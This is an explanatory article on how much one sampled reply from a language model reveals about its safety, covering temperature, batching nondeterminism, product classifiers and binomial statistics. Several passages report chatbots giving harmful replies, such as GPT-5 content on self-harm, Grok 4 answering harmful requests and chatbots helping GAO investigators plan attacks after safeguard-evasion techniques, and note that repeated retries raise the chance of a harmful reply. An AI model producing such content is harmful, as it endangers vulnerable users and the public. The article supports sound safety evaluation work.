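# Single samples of nondeterministic model outputs as evidence about safety

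## What is a single-sample safety test?

In a single-sample safety test, someone sends a language model one harmful request, reads the one reply, and draws a conclusion about how safe the model is. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on one. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapons instructions or advice on self-harm. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a model will answer a given request, and journalists and researchers often do so in the days after a launch. But a language model usually draws its reply at random from many possible replies, so it may refuse a request and then answer the same request in full a few minutes later.

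Suppose a company launches a model, and a reporter asks it for an email that would trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. The model writes the email. The reporter sends the request only once and publishes a story about a new model that helps fraudsters. A second reporter sends the model an identical request, receives a refusal, and publishes a story about a model that resists misuse. Both reporters accurately described the one reply they saw.

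Reports of real tests seldom give enough detail to show how the tester sampled. xAI released its model Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and over the next two days an anonymous tester tried it on seven harmful requests, deliberately avoiding elaborate tricks. The tester posted the results on the forum LessWrong as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, and Futurism reported the verdict to a wider audience. The post described a harmful answer to every request but did not report how many times the tester had sent each one, or whether the model had refused any attempts. The tester could have written the same post after trying each request once or a dozen times, but these would be different evidence.

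### How a reply comes about, and who labels it

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word, or a comma. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. A prompt is the text of a request, and a sample is one reply to a prompt generated in this way.

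Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose that only two tokens can open the reply to some harmful request, "Sorry" with probability 0.8 and "Sure" with probability 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the four-to-one odds in favor of "Sorry" become sixteen to one, and the probability of "Sure" falls to about 0.06. At temperature 2, the odds shrink to two to one, and the probability of "Sure" rises to about 0.33.

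Setting the temperature to 0 requests greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. In the example, the reply would open with "Sorry" every time. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so a tester who reuses the same seed can in principle repeat them. People using a chatbot's app usually control neither setting, but researchers control both. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that greedy decoding dominates research on attacks against models, although chatbots in public use mostly sample with some randomness. Greedy results therefore come from a setting that the public rarely encounters.

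A person or model, called the judge, must then decide whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal, meaning that it declines the request. In a quick test, the judge is the tester. In large tests, the judge is usually another language model. For example, *GPT-5*, OpenAI's safety report on the model of that name, describes grading models that check each output against OpenAI's policies.

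Many replies fall between refusing and answering. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, with 20 samples per prompt and model, and had judges label each reply as a refusal, full compliance, or a partial reply that gives limited information with warnings. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same 35,005 replies and agreed on 89.1% of them. Of the 30,453 replies that the Llama judge labeled refusals, the Claude judge labeled 1,580 partial and 940 fully compliant. So "harmful" in any test result means harmful according to a particular judge, and a second judge would label some replies differently.

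### The per-prompt rate and the figures built on it

The per-prompt rate, written p, is the probability that one sample for a given prompt, under stated settings, is harmful. In principle one could list every reply that the model might give, have the judge label each, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones:

p = Σ P(reply | prompt, settings), summed over all replies that the judge labels harmful.

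Nobody can draw up such a list, because there are too many possible replies. Testers instead estimate p by sending the same prompt n times and dividing the number of harmful replies by n. With n = 1, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, whatever the value of p. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, p itself would be 0 or 1 and a single sample would reveal it, but Larsen found that some labels also changed between greedy runs.

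One of Larsen's prompts, a request for copyrighted content, produced 2 refusals, 11 partial replies and 7 full answers in 20 samples. A tester who sent this prompt once could have recorded any of the three labels. The estimate of p is 0.35 if only full answers count as harmful, and 0.9 if partial replies count too. The samples span four temperatures, so both estimates describe a mixture of settings rather than any single one.

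The definition ties p to stated settings, including the model version and any filters the developer has added, because p can change with them. Within a week of the Grok 4 launch, the LessWrong tester added a note saying that xAI had begun blocking certain queries by keyword, but not the methods in the post. For a request that the new filter caught, p would be different on July 10 and July 15.

Most published figures cover many prompts. The average rate over a set of m prompts is the mean of their per-prompt rates, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)/m. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts yields a harmful reply. With one attempt per request, ASR@1 estimates the average rate. With more attempts, ASR@N can differ from the average rate by an amount that depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts. For example, two hypothetical models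 might receive the same ten harmful prompts. Model A has a one-in-ten chance of answering each prompt, while Model B always answers one particular prompt and never answers the other nine.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt rate p | 0.1 on all ten prompts | 1 on one prompt, 0 on nine |
| Average rate | 10% | 10% |
| Expected ASR@1 | 10% | 10% |
| Expected ASR@10 | 65% | 10% |

The 65% is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts at a prompt produces a harmful reply. The two models are equally risky on average for a user who asks once, but model A is much riskier for a user willing to ask ten times. Beyer and colleagues object that papers on attacks often blur this difference by comparing "single-trial" methods, which test one prepared prompt once, with "many-trial" methods, which keep querying until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

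Rates measured in a test are estimates, and an estimate needs some statement of its precision. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies, usually about 95%, if each study drew new prompts from the same source. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, so the estimated rate is 50% and the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval is for the average rate over prompts like those in the set, not for p on any single prompt. Beyer and colleagues add that real users' requests may be quite unlike a benchmark's, which makes the uncertainty about real-world safety larger than the interval suggests.

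### What testers claim from one reply

A tester who has one reply from a model usually claims that the model refuses the request, that it will answer the request, or that it is safer or less safe than another model. These claims are about different quantities, and a headline can substitute one for another without anyone noticing.

"The model refuses this request" means that p for that prompt is zero or small enough to ignore. How small it must be depends on who is asking. At a p of 0.05 the model refuses nineteen times in twenty, which most people would call refusing, but someone who sent the prompt fifty times would very probably get an answer. That person needs to know the chance of at least one harmful reply in N attempts, which ASR@N averages over a set of requests. The claim also applies only to one wording of the request. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which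 audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on simulated attack planning. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the chatbots declined some requests at first, but within 12 hours of testing on each platform investigators had information that the auditors thought could assist an attack. The investigators used techniques for getting past the safeguards and did not just resend one prompt, so even a very low p for the original wording would not have ruled out this result.

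"The model will answer this request" is also about p for one prompt, but it can mean either that the model sometimes gives a harmful answer, so p is above zero, or that it normally does, so p is close to one. The title of the LessWrong post makes a stronger claim than either. To deny that a model has any meaningful guardrails is to claim that its average rate of harmful answers is high across harmful requests in general, and the tester had tried seven requests of their own choosing. A commenter under the post reported xAI's position that Grok 4 "robustly refuses" harmful queries, which is also a claim about an average. Without an agreed set of requests, the tester and the company could both be accurately describing what they had seen.

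A claim that one model is safer than another is about the difference between two rates. These may be the values of p on a single prompt or the average rates over many prompts, and readers will generally assume the latter. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made such a claim in 2025 about OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the group's researchers sent each model 120 prompts on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to Futurism, 63 of 120 responses from GPT-5 contained harmful content, compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. Since each model gave 120 responses to 120 prompts, the researchers apparently took one sample per prompt.

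Futurism also picked out individual prompts that GPT-5 answered and GPT-4o refused, including a request for help with a fictionalised suicide note. Each such pair is a single-sample comparison, and a second run might reverse it. The totals are better evidence, but they are weaker than they look. The method that Beyer and colleagues used gives 95% intervals of roughly 43% to 62% for GPT-5 and 34% to 53% for GPT-4o. A gap of nine percentage points on 120 prompts is too small to rank the models securely. The overlap between the intervals does not prove the models equal, though, and a prompt-by-prompt analysis might separate them more sharply because both received the same prompts. OpenAI objected to the settings tested, saying that the study did not reflect changes made to ChatGPT in early October, including an updated GPT-5, and implying that the rates had since changed.

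Comparing two models also requires giving them the same requests. The Government Accountability Office gave each chatbot one of two attack scenarios, so, as IBTimes UK notes, the platforms' results cannot be compared with each other.

### One sample each for hundreds of prompts

Standard safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, also usually take one sample per prompt, according to Larsen. Beyer and colleagues count 100 to 500 harmful prompts in the commonly used sets, although individual papers have cut them to as few as 40. These benchmarks differ from a single-sample test in more than scale, because they produce an average rate, which chance affects much less than it affects one label.

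Suppose that a benchmark has 300 prompts and that p, the probability of a harmful reply, is 0.3 for every one. The label on any single prompt then depends on chance. But the expected number of harmful replies is 90, with a standard deviation of about 8, so most runs will put the average rate within three percentage points or so of 30%, because chance variation on different prompts tends to cancel out. Larsen concludes from the instability of labels that one sample per prompt is not enough for a reliable assessment. That is right for the label of a particular prompt, but the argument has less force against an average over 876 prompts, where much of the instability cancels out.

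A one-sample benchmark cannot measure p for any single prompt, or ASR@N for any N above one. Models A and B from the table would tend to score the same on it. Telling them apart takes repeated samples of the same prompt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had collected such samples in an earlier test of ChatGPT, which PBS covered in August 2025 in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The Center's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that researchers wrote 60 prompts and sent each one 20 times, and that 53% of the 1,200 responses were harmful. That percentage would fit a model that always gave harmful responses to 32 of the prompts and never to the other 28, or one that gave harmful responses to every prompt about half the time. Counting the harmful responses to each prompt separately would show which description is closer to the truth.

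## Why does the same prompt get different answers?

In an ordinary chatbot, most of the difference between two replies to the same prompt comes from the random draw that picks each token. Rounding errors on shared servers add some variation, even when a tester has asked for no randomness. The company that runs the chatbot may also change the model, the hidden instructions or the filters, sometimes from one day to the next.

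### The random draw

The software turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. For a token i with score zᵢ, at temperature T, the probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so that the probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature 1, a lead of one point multiplies a token's odds against a rival by about 2.7, and a lead of three points multiplies them by about 20.

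Suppose again that only two tokens can open the reply to a harmful request. The token that opens a refusal has a score of 4, and the token that opens compliance has a score of 1. At temperature 1, the probability of compliance is e¹/(e⁴ + e¹) = 2.72/57.32, or 4.7%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the scores to 8 and 2 before the exponential is applied, and the probability of compliance falls to 0.25%.

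| Temperature | Reply opens with a refusal | Reply opens with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and uses greedy decoding.

To draw a token, the software generates a number between 0 and 1 that behaves as if it were random. In the example at temperature 1, a number below 0.953 selects the refusal and a higher number selects compliance. Reusing a seed repeats the sequence of numbers, but the tokens are certain to repeat only if the probabilities are also identical.

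Two other settings can remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a threshold unrelated to the per-prompt rate). In the example, the refusal token has a probability of 95.3% at temperature 1, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the compliance token and the reply always opens with a refusal. With a top-p of 0.99, the compliance token keeps its 4.7%. Two testers who both sample at temperature 1 could therefore measure different rates if their top-p settings differ.

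The opening matters because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores. The likeliest next tokens after "Sure, here is" begin the requested material, while those after "I'm sorry, but" explain a refusal. A model can still start to comply and then back out, or decline and then supply harmful details anyway. Suppose that, at temperature 1, 90% of the replies that open with compliance turn out harmful, along with 2% of those that open with a refusal. The per-prompt rate of harmful replies is then 0.047 × 0.9 + 0.953 × 0.02, or about 6%. More than two-thirds of the harmful replies would open with compliance, even though fewer than one in twenty of all replies do.

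Later tokens can also change the direction of a reply, and the number of possible replies grows very quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Replies from reasoning models have even more opportunities to diverge, because these models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The random draw that determines whether the model refuses or answers may come hundreds of tokens before the text that a chatbot's user sees.

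### Why temperature 0 still varies

On a shared server, a model at temperature 0 often doesn't give the same reply every time, even though greedy decoding removes the draw. Rounding is the first part of the reason. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same with the second 4, and finishes with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

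Real models keep more digits than this, but not many more. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, stores 1.00012 as exactly 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). Every score a model produces depends on a long series of sums in which such rounding errors can arise.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is processing. Servers use graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work in parallel, and they process several users' requests together in a batch to keep those cores busy. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how batch size affects the arithmetic. When a batch is large, each core can carry out whole sums alone. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give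 the parts to different cores and then add up the subtotals. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding.

A model's token scores can vary slightly with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. A person who sends the same prompt twice, a minute apart, may therefore get slightly different scores from an unchanged model. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks a different token.

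Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that answers differ because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. It says that the programs used to run a language model do not normally add numbers in order of arrival. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives identical results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) provide further evidence for the lab's view in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran passages of text through a small model twice, one passage at a time, and the top-scoring token was the same at every position. When they ran the same passages in batches of 32, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%.

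All 62 changes happened where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, as they were at only 4.3% of positions. In the coarser bfloat16 format, batching shifted the gap between the top two scores by more, but 99.9% of the shifts were no larger than 0.375, too small to reverse a three-point lead like the one in the worked example. At temperature 0, then, batching can change the answer mainly on prompts where the model's top scores are nearly tied.

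Small rates of change per token can add up over a whole reply, because a single changed token can change the text that follows. At 0.19% per token, a reply of 300 tokens would contain at least one change about 43% of the time, if the changes were independent. On a set of grade-school math problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of replies differed somewhere when run in a batch of 32 instead of alone.

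They also found that the effect can disappear by accident. With inputs of 512 tokens, one model gave identical scores at every batch size they tried. With inputs of 384 tokens, its scores were identical in batches of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who repeats one prompt and sees no variation therefore cannot assume that a longer or shorter prompt would show none either.

### Making replies repeatable, and the price

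The best-known demonstration of variation at temperature 0 comes from Thinking Machines Lab. The company sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The replies included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

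The company then replaced the kernels, the programs that carry out the sums, with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. This is strong evidence that changing batch sizes caused the variation, but it doesn't show that the variation would alter a safety verdict. Both accounts of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and a judge might have given all 80 texts the same label.

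Repeatable replies take longer to produce. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, the company's server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with its usual software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, or 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them. The slowdown is smaller in a later version, which the developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, made by building these kernels into it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. A company serving millions of users would have to buy substantially more computing power to offer it to everyone.

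Even batch-invariant kernels guarantee repeatable results only on one type of hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a method for getting identical results on different types of GPU. The differences can be large for reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve set-ups. For a model of similar size that answers without long reasoning, it was under two points. With 32-bit numbers, which store far more digits, the reasoning model's standard deviation fell to zero, but that format needs roughly twice the memory and computation, according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty.

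Rounding also has an effect above temperature 0. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models in batches of different sizes and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 moved much less. The compliance token in the worked example, at 4.7%, would therefore be fairly steady, while a token at 40% would drift more. Even with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, p can change a little with server traffic. A seed alone also cannot guarantee a repeat, because if the random number falls very near the boundary between two tokens, a small shift in the boundary will change which one the software picks.

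### Does batching change refusals?

The experiments above used biographies, math problems and general knowledge questions. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether batching also turns refusals into answers. The paper combines four studies by one independent researcher, all using greedy decoding, and appeared at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

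In the initial study, Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts in batches of different sizes and compared the labels of their replies. Some prompts tested safety, for example with harmful requests, and others tested capability, with questions on knowledge and reasoning. The label changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the capability comparisons. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that batching disturbs safety behavior more than three times as often as other behavior.

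Kadadekar then corrected this result. An automatic scoring program had assigned the labels, so he read 63 of the apparent changes himself and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the program had misread one of the refusals. The correction lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or roughly one comparison in 600. This figure is approximate because it rests on 63 cases that only he reviewed.

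The gap between safety and capability also nearly disappeared in a larger study. Across 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Safety labels changed in 0% to 2.39% of comparisons, depending on the model. Models whose wording changed most under batching also tended to have the most label changes. Kadadekar scored this study automatically too, without the manual correction, so its rates may be too high for the same reason as the original 0.51%.

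Batching also did not consistently make the models less safe. In the 15-model study, 159 answers became refusals and 81 refusals became answers. A separate study varied the other requests that shared a batch, and 28 of the 31 resulting changes were in the unsafe direction. That study found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and 31 changes is a small sample to generalize from.

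The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Kadadekar, who took 55 cases whose scores had changed in the initial study and reran them on one server. With the usual software, the label changed in 22 of them. With batch-invariant kernels, neither the label nor the text changed in any of them. Batching therefore caused the changes, at least on that server.

These rates are small compared with the variation that sampling can produce. Even the 4.7% chance of a compliant opening in the worked example is about thirty times the corrected rate. A reporter who gets a refusal from a chatbot and then an answer has probably seen the effect of random sampling rather than other people's traffic. But the evidence comes from small models, and Kadadekar cautions against extending his results to very large ones.

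### The product around the model

The model behind a chatbot receives more text than the user types. The developer usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user may never see. The chatbot may also insert the date, notes from earlier conversations, or passages from a web search. Hydari and Iqbal stress that when this surrounding text differs, the model is answering a different prompt, even if the visible request is identical. The two reporters in the opening example might have typed the same words and still sent the model different prompts. Setting a seed would not have prevented this, because a seed fixes only the random numbers.

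A refusal may also come from something other than the model under test. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes safety classifiers, which are separate programs that run alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and can decline a request. The developer's software then receives a refusal with a category attached and can pass the request to a different model. A tester using somebody else's app may therefore see a refusal that Fable 5.1 did not write, or an answer from a model they did not mean to test. Anthropic lists the classifiers among the differences between Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same capabilities but is available only to approved customers, so results from one may not apply to the other.

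A measurement of what the public can get out of a chatbot should include the product's filters and instructions, and p is then the rate for the whole product. Those filters and instructions make it harder to measure how well the developer trained the model itself. Readers can seldom tell from a single reply in an app which part of the product produced it.

Products also change over time. Within a week of launching Grok 4, xAI added a keyword filter, which became known because a tester noticed it. Many changes are harder to see from outside. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to replies from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. The code identifies the model and server configuration that produced the reply. It changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which the company says may happen a few times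 a year. People who use an app normally don't see such a code.

If a chatbot refuses a prompt on Monday and complies on Friday, the cause could be chance or an update, and a tester would need to repeat the prompt several times on each day to distinguish them. If the chatbot refused twenty times out of twenty on Monday and ten out of twenty on Friday, the difference would be very hard to attribute to chance, although the tester would still not know what had changed.

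### Which settings can a tester control?

Researchers who use an API have traditionally been able to choose the temperature, but several recent models no longer allow it. In 2025, Anthropic let developers set any temperature from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, and warned that even at 0 the results would not be fully deterministic. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's temperature must be 1 or left unset, top-p must be 0.99 or left unset, and top-k is not available, so greedy decoding is impossible with it on Amazon's cloud service. Some older models remain adjustable. A November 2026 note in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) refers to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which implies that the model still accepts them.

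Sampling settings that have no effect can mislead researchers more than missing ones. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. If a request includes these settings, they are ignored and the request still goes through. A researcher who asks for temperature 0 would see no error message and might publish a sampled result as a greedy one.

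The same mistake can arise in the researcher's own tools. Agno, which makes software for building applications on language models, announced in 2026 that it had fixed a fault in its connection to Claude. The software had treated a temperature of 0 as if it were unset, so the model ran at its default of about 1. Anyone who ran a safety test at 0 through the faulty version would have recorded the wrong temperature. Researchers can roughly check for this kind of fault by sending the same prompt several times. If the replies differ within the first few words, and this happens with many prompts, that suggests the software is sampling. Rounding alone changes a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, and the thousand replies about Feynman were identical for 102 tokens.

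Setting a seed does not guarantee the same output. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to repeat a result when the seed and other settings are the same, and says the outputs will "mostly" be identical if the system fingerprint also matches. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, tells developers that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer replies will generally vary more. The greater variation in longer replies fits the rounding explanation, because each additional token is another chance for two runs to diverge.

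OpenAI may be withdrawing even this limited control. In a post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the Responses API has no seed setting and that the Chat Completions API marks it as deprecated, which usually means the company plans to remove it. A forum post is weak evidence of a company's plans, but a tester should check that the seed still works before relying on it.

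Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can make its outputs much more repeatable. LMSYS reports that SGLang's repeatable mode accepts a seed for each request and reproduces replies sampled above temperature 0 as well as greedy ones. In its tests of 50 runs each, the usual software produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input at temperature 0, while the repeatable mode always produced one. Someone testing a commercial chatbot cannot use this mode unless the company that runs the servers switches it on.

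### What a repeatable reply leaves out

Even if a tester could remove every source of variation and get the same reply each time, that reply would be only one of those users could get. Suppose the model gives a refusal opening a score of 4 and a compliant one a score of 1. Greedy decoding would open with a refusal every time, and the tester might well conclude that the model never answers the request. At temperature 1, users would get the compliant opening about once in every 21 attempts.

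Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk. If compliance scored 1.1 and refusal scored 1.0, greedy decoding would open with compliance every time, but users at temperature 1 would see that opening on about 52% of attempts. In both cases the greedy test shows which opening is more likely, but not by how much.

Greedy results also describe a setting that public chatbots rarely use and that customers of Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's service cannot choose. Yuan and colleagues, whose main concern is reproducibility, also prefer random sampling with several runs when researchers have the resources, and suggest using 32-bit numbers when they must rely on a single greedy run.

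Fixing a seed at a realistic temperature avoids the mismatch in settings but still yields only one draw. On a perfectly repeatable server, a thousand runs with the seed fixed at 42 would produce the same reply a thousand times, and the tester would learn no more about p than from one run. If the tester used a different seed for each run, the thousand replies would be separate draws and would give a close estimate of p. Another researcher with the same set-up and the list of seeds could reproduce every reply.

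## What does one refusal or one harmful reply show?

For simplicity, suppose that every reply is either harmful or a refusal. A single reply is then one random draw, harmful with probability p and a refusal with probability 1 − p. The tester sees the reply but not p. Larsen observes that single-shot safety tests implicitly treat a model's replies as deterministic. When replies vary, a single reply is much weaker evidence about p than such tests assume, and its strength depends on what the reply was and how the tester came to publish it.

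### Which rates fit a single reply?

Statisticians can calculate a confidence interval for p even from one draw. A common choice for small samples is the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, which dates from 1934. The 95% interval excludes any value of p for which either a result at least as low as the observed one or a result at least as high would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

Suppose the model refuses. If p, the probability of a harmful reply, were 0.99, a refusal would happen only 1% of the time, so the test rejects 0.99. If p were 0.9, it would happen 10% of the time, so 0.9 remains possible. The cutoff is at 1 − p = 0.025, so the interval runs from 0 to 97.5%. After a harmful reply, the same reasoning gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

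*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the formulas for n identical results. If all n replies are refusals, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If all n are harmful, the lower limit is (α/2)^(1/n). Setting n to 1 gives the limits above, and a larger n gives a narrower interval.

A tester who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on one side of the interval, an option *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) also covers. One refusal then gives an upper limit of 95% for p, with 95% confidence.

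These intervals are wide partly because the method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, p, is. With one draw, coverage is higher than 95%, and if p is between 2.5% and 97.5%, the interval always contains p because both possible intervals do. The textbook formula, the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly here. It estimates the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With one reply, p̂ is 0 or 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so a single refusal produces an interval from 0% to 0%.

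### Why a harmful reply can be stronger evidence

The intervals after a refusal and after a harmful reply are mirror images, but the two results are not equally useful for testing safety claims. A likelihood ratio shows the difference by comparing how probable the observed reply would be under two possible values of p.

If a model's rate of harmful replies to a prompt is either 0.5 or 0.001, one harmful reply is 500 times as probable under the higher rate. A refusal has a probability of 0.5 under the higher rate and 0.999 under the lower one, so it favors the lower rate by only about 2 to 1.

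| Rates compared | After a harmful reply | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0 | Rules out 0 | 1.4 to 1 in favor of 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.001 | 500 to 1 in favor of 0.5 | 2 to 1 in favor of 0.001 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 3 to 1 in favor of 0.9 | 7 to 1 in favor of 0.3 |
| 0.999 and 0.5 | 2 to 1 in favor of 0.999 | 500 to 1 in favor of 0.5 |

One harmful reply disproves the claim that a model never answers a request, but one refusal is only weak evidence for that claim, because a model that answers three times in ten would still refuse 70% of the time.

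The last row of the table shows that a refusal can be just as strong as evidence against a claim that the model almost always answers. The asymmetry arises because developers usually claim rates near zero, which would make a harmful reply surprising but not a refusal. A harmful reply is also weak evidence that p is high. It favors a rate of 0.9 over a rate of 0.3 by only 3 to 1, although most people would regard a model with the higher rate as far less safe.

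### What the tester believed beforehand

A likelihood ratio measures how far one reply should move someone's opinion, but their final opinion also depends on their initial one. In Bayesian statistics, the initial opinion is called the prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of p before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the observed reply, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

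The simplest prior for p, the probability of a harmful reply, is uniform. It treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and has an average of one-half. After a refusal, the posterior density is 2(1 − p), which falls in a straight line from 2 at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. Its average is one-third, and it leaves a 25% chance that p is above 0.5. After a harmful reply, the density is 2p, the average is two-thirds, and the chance that p is above 0.5 is 75%.

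Now suppose a tester starts from the same uniform prior but has already seen 98 refusals in a row, which lowers the average of the posterior to 1%. If the 99th reply is harmful, the average rises to 2/101, or about 2%. The same harmful reply would have moved a tester with no earlier results from 50% to 67%. Both testers have updated correctly, but the first now thinks the model very rarely answers the request, while the second thinks it usually does.

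A harmful reply can still greatly change the view of someone who starts out confident in the model. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that an update has broken a chatbot's safeguards. If it has, the probability p of a harmful reply is 0.5, and otherwise p is 0.001. A harmful reply raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 83%, while a refusal lowers it to 0.5%. The harmful reply has such a large effect because a working system would very rarely produce one. If a working system could easily have a p of 0.05, the reply would be much weaker evidence of a fault.

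*On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) examines the alternatives to the Bayesian approach at sample sizes from 1 to 100 and argues for the Bayesian one. For a single reply, though, the choice of prior matters so much that a tester should state it. A uniform prior is hard to defend for a model trained to refuse, because it implies a 90% chance that p is above 0.1 before anyone has sent a prompt.

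### When the published reply was not the only one

These calculations all assume that the tester settled on the prompt before testing, that the published reply came from the first attempt, and that the tester would have published the result whatever the reply was. A reader who sees one screenshot usually cannot check these assumptions.

A tester who keeps trying has a better chance of finding a harmful reply. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the first is a refusal is 1 − p, the chance that the first two are both refusals is (1 − p)², and the chance that all N are refusals is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one harmful reply is whatever remains:

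P(at least one harmful reply in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to a prompt, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one. Publishing only that reply would give the impression that the model complied on the first attempt, although it refuses 99 times in 100.

| Per-prompt rate p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
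|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies only if each attempt starts a new conversation. If the tester asks again in the same chat, the model's input includes the earlier refusal, and p may change. People who want a harmful answer can also retry, so the formula measures risk as well as the chance of misleading evidence.

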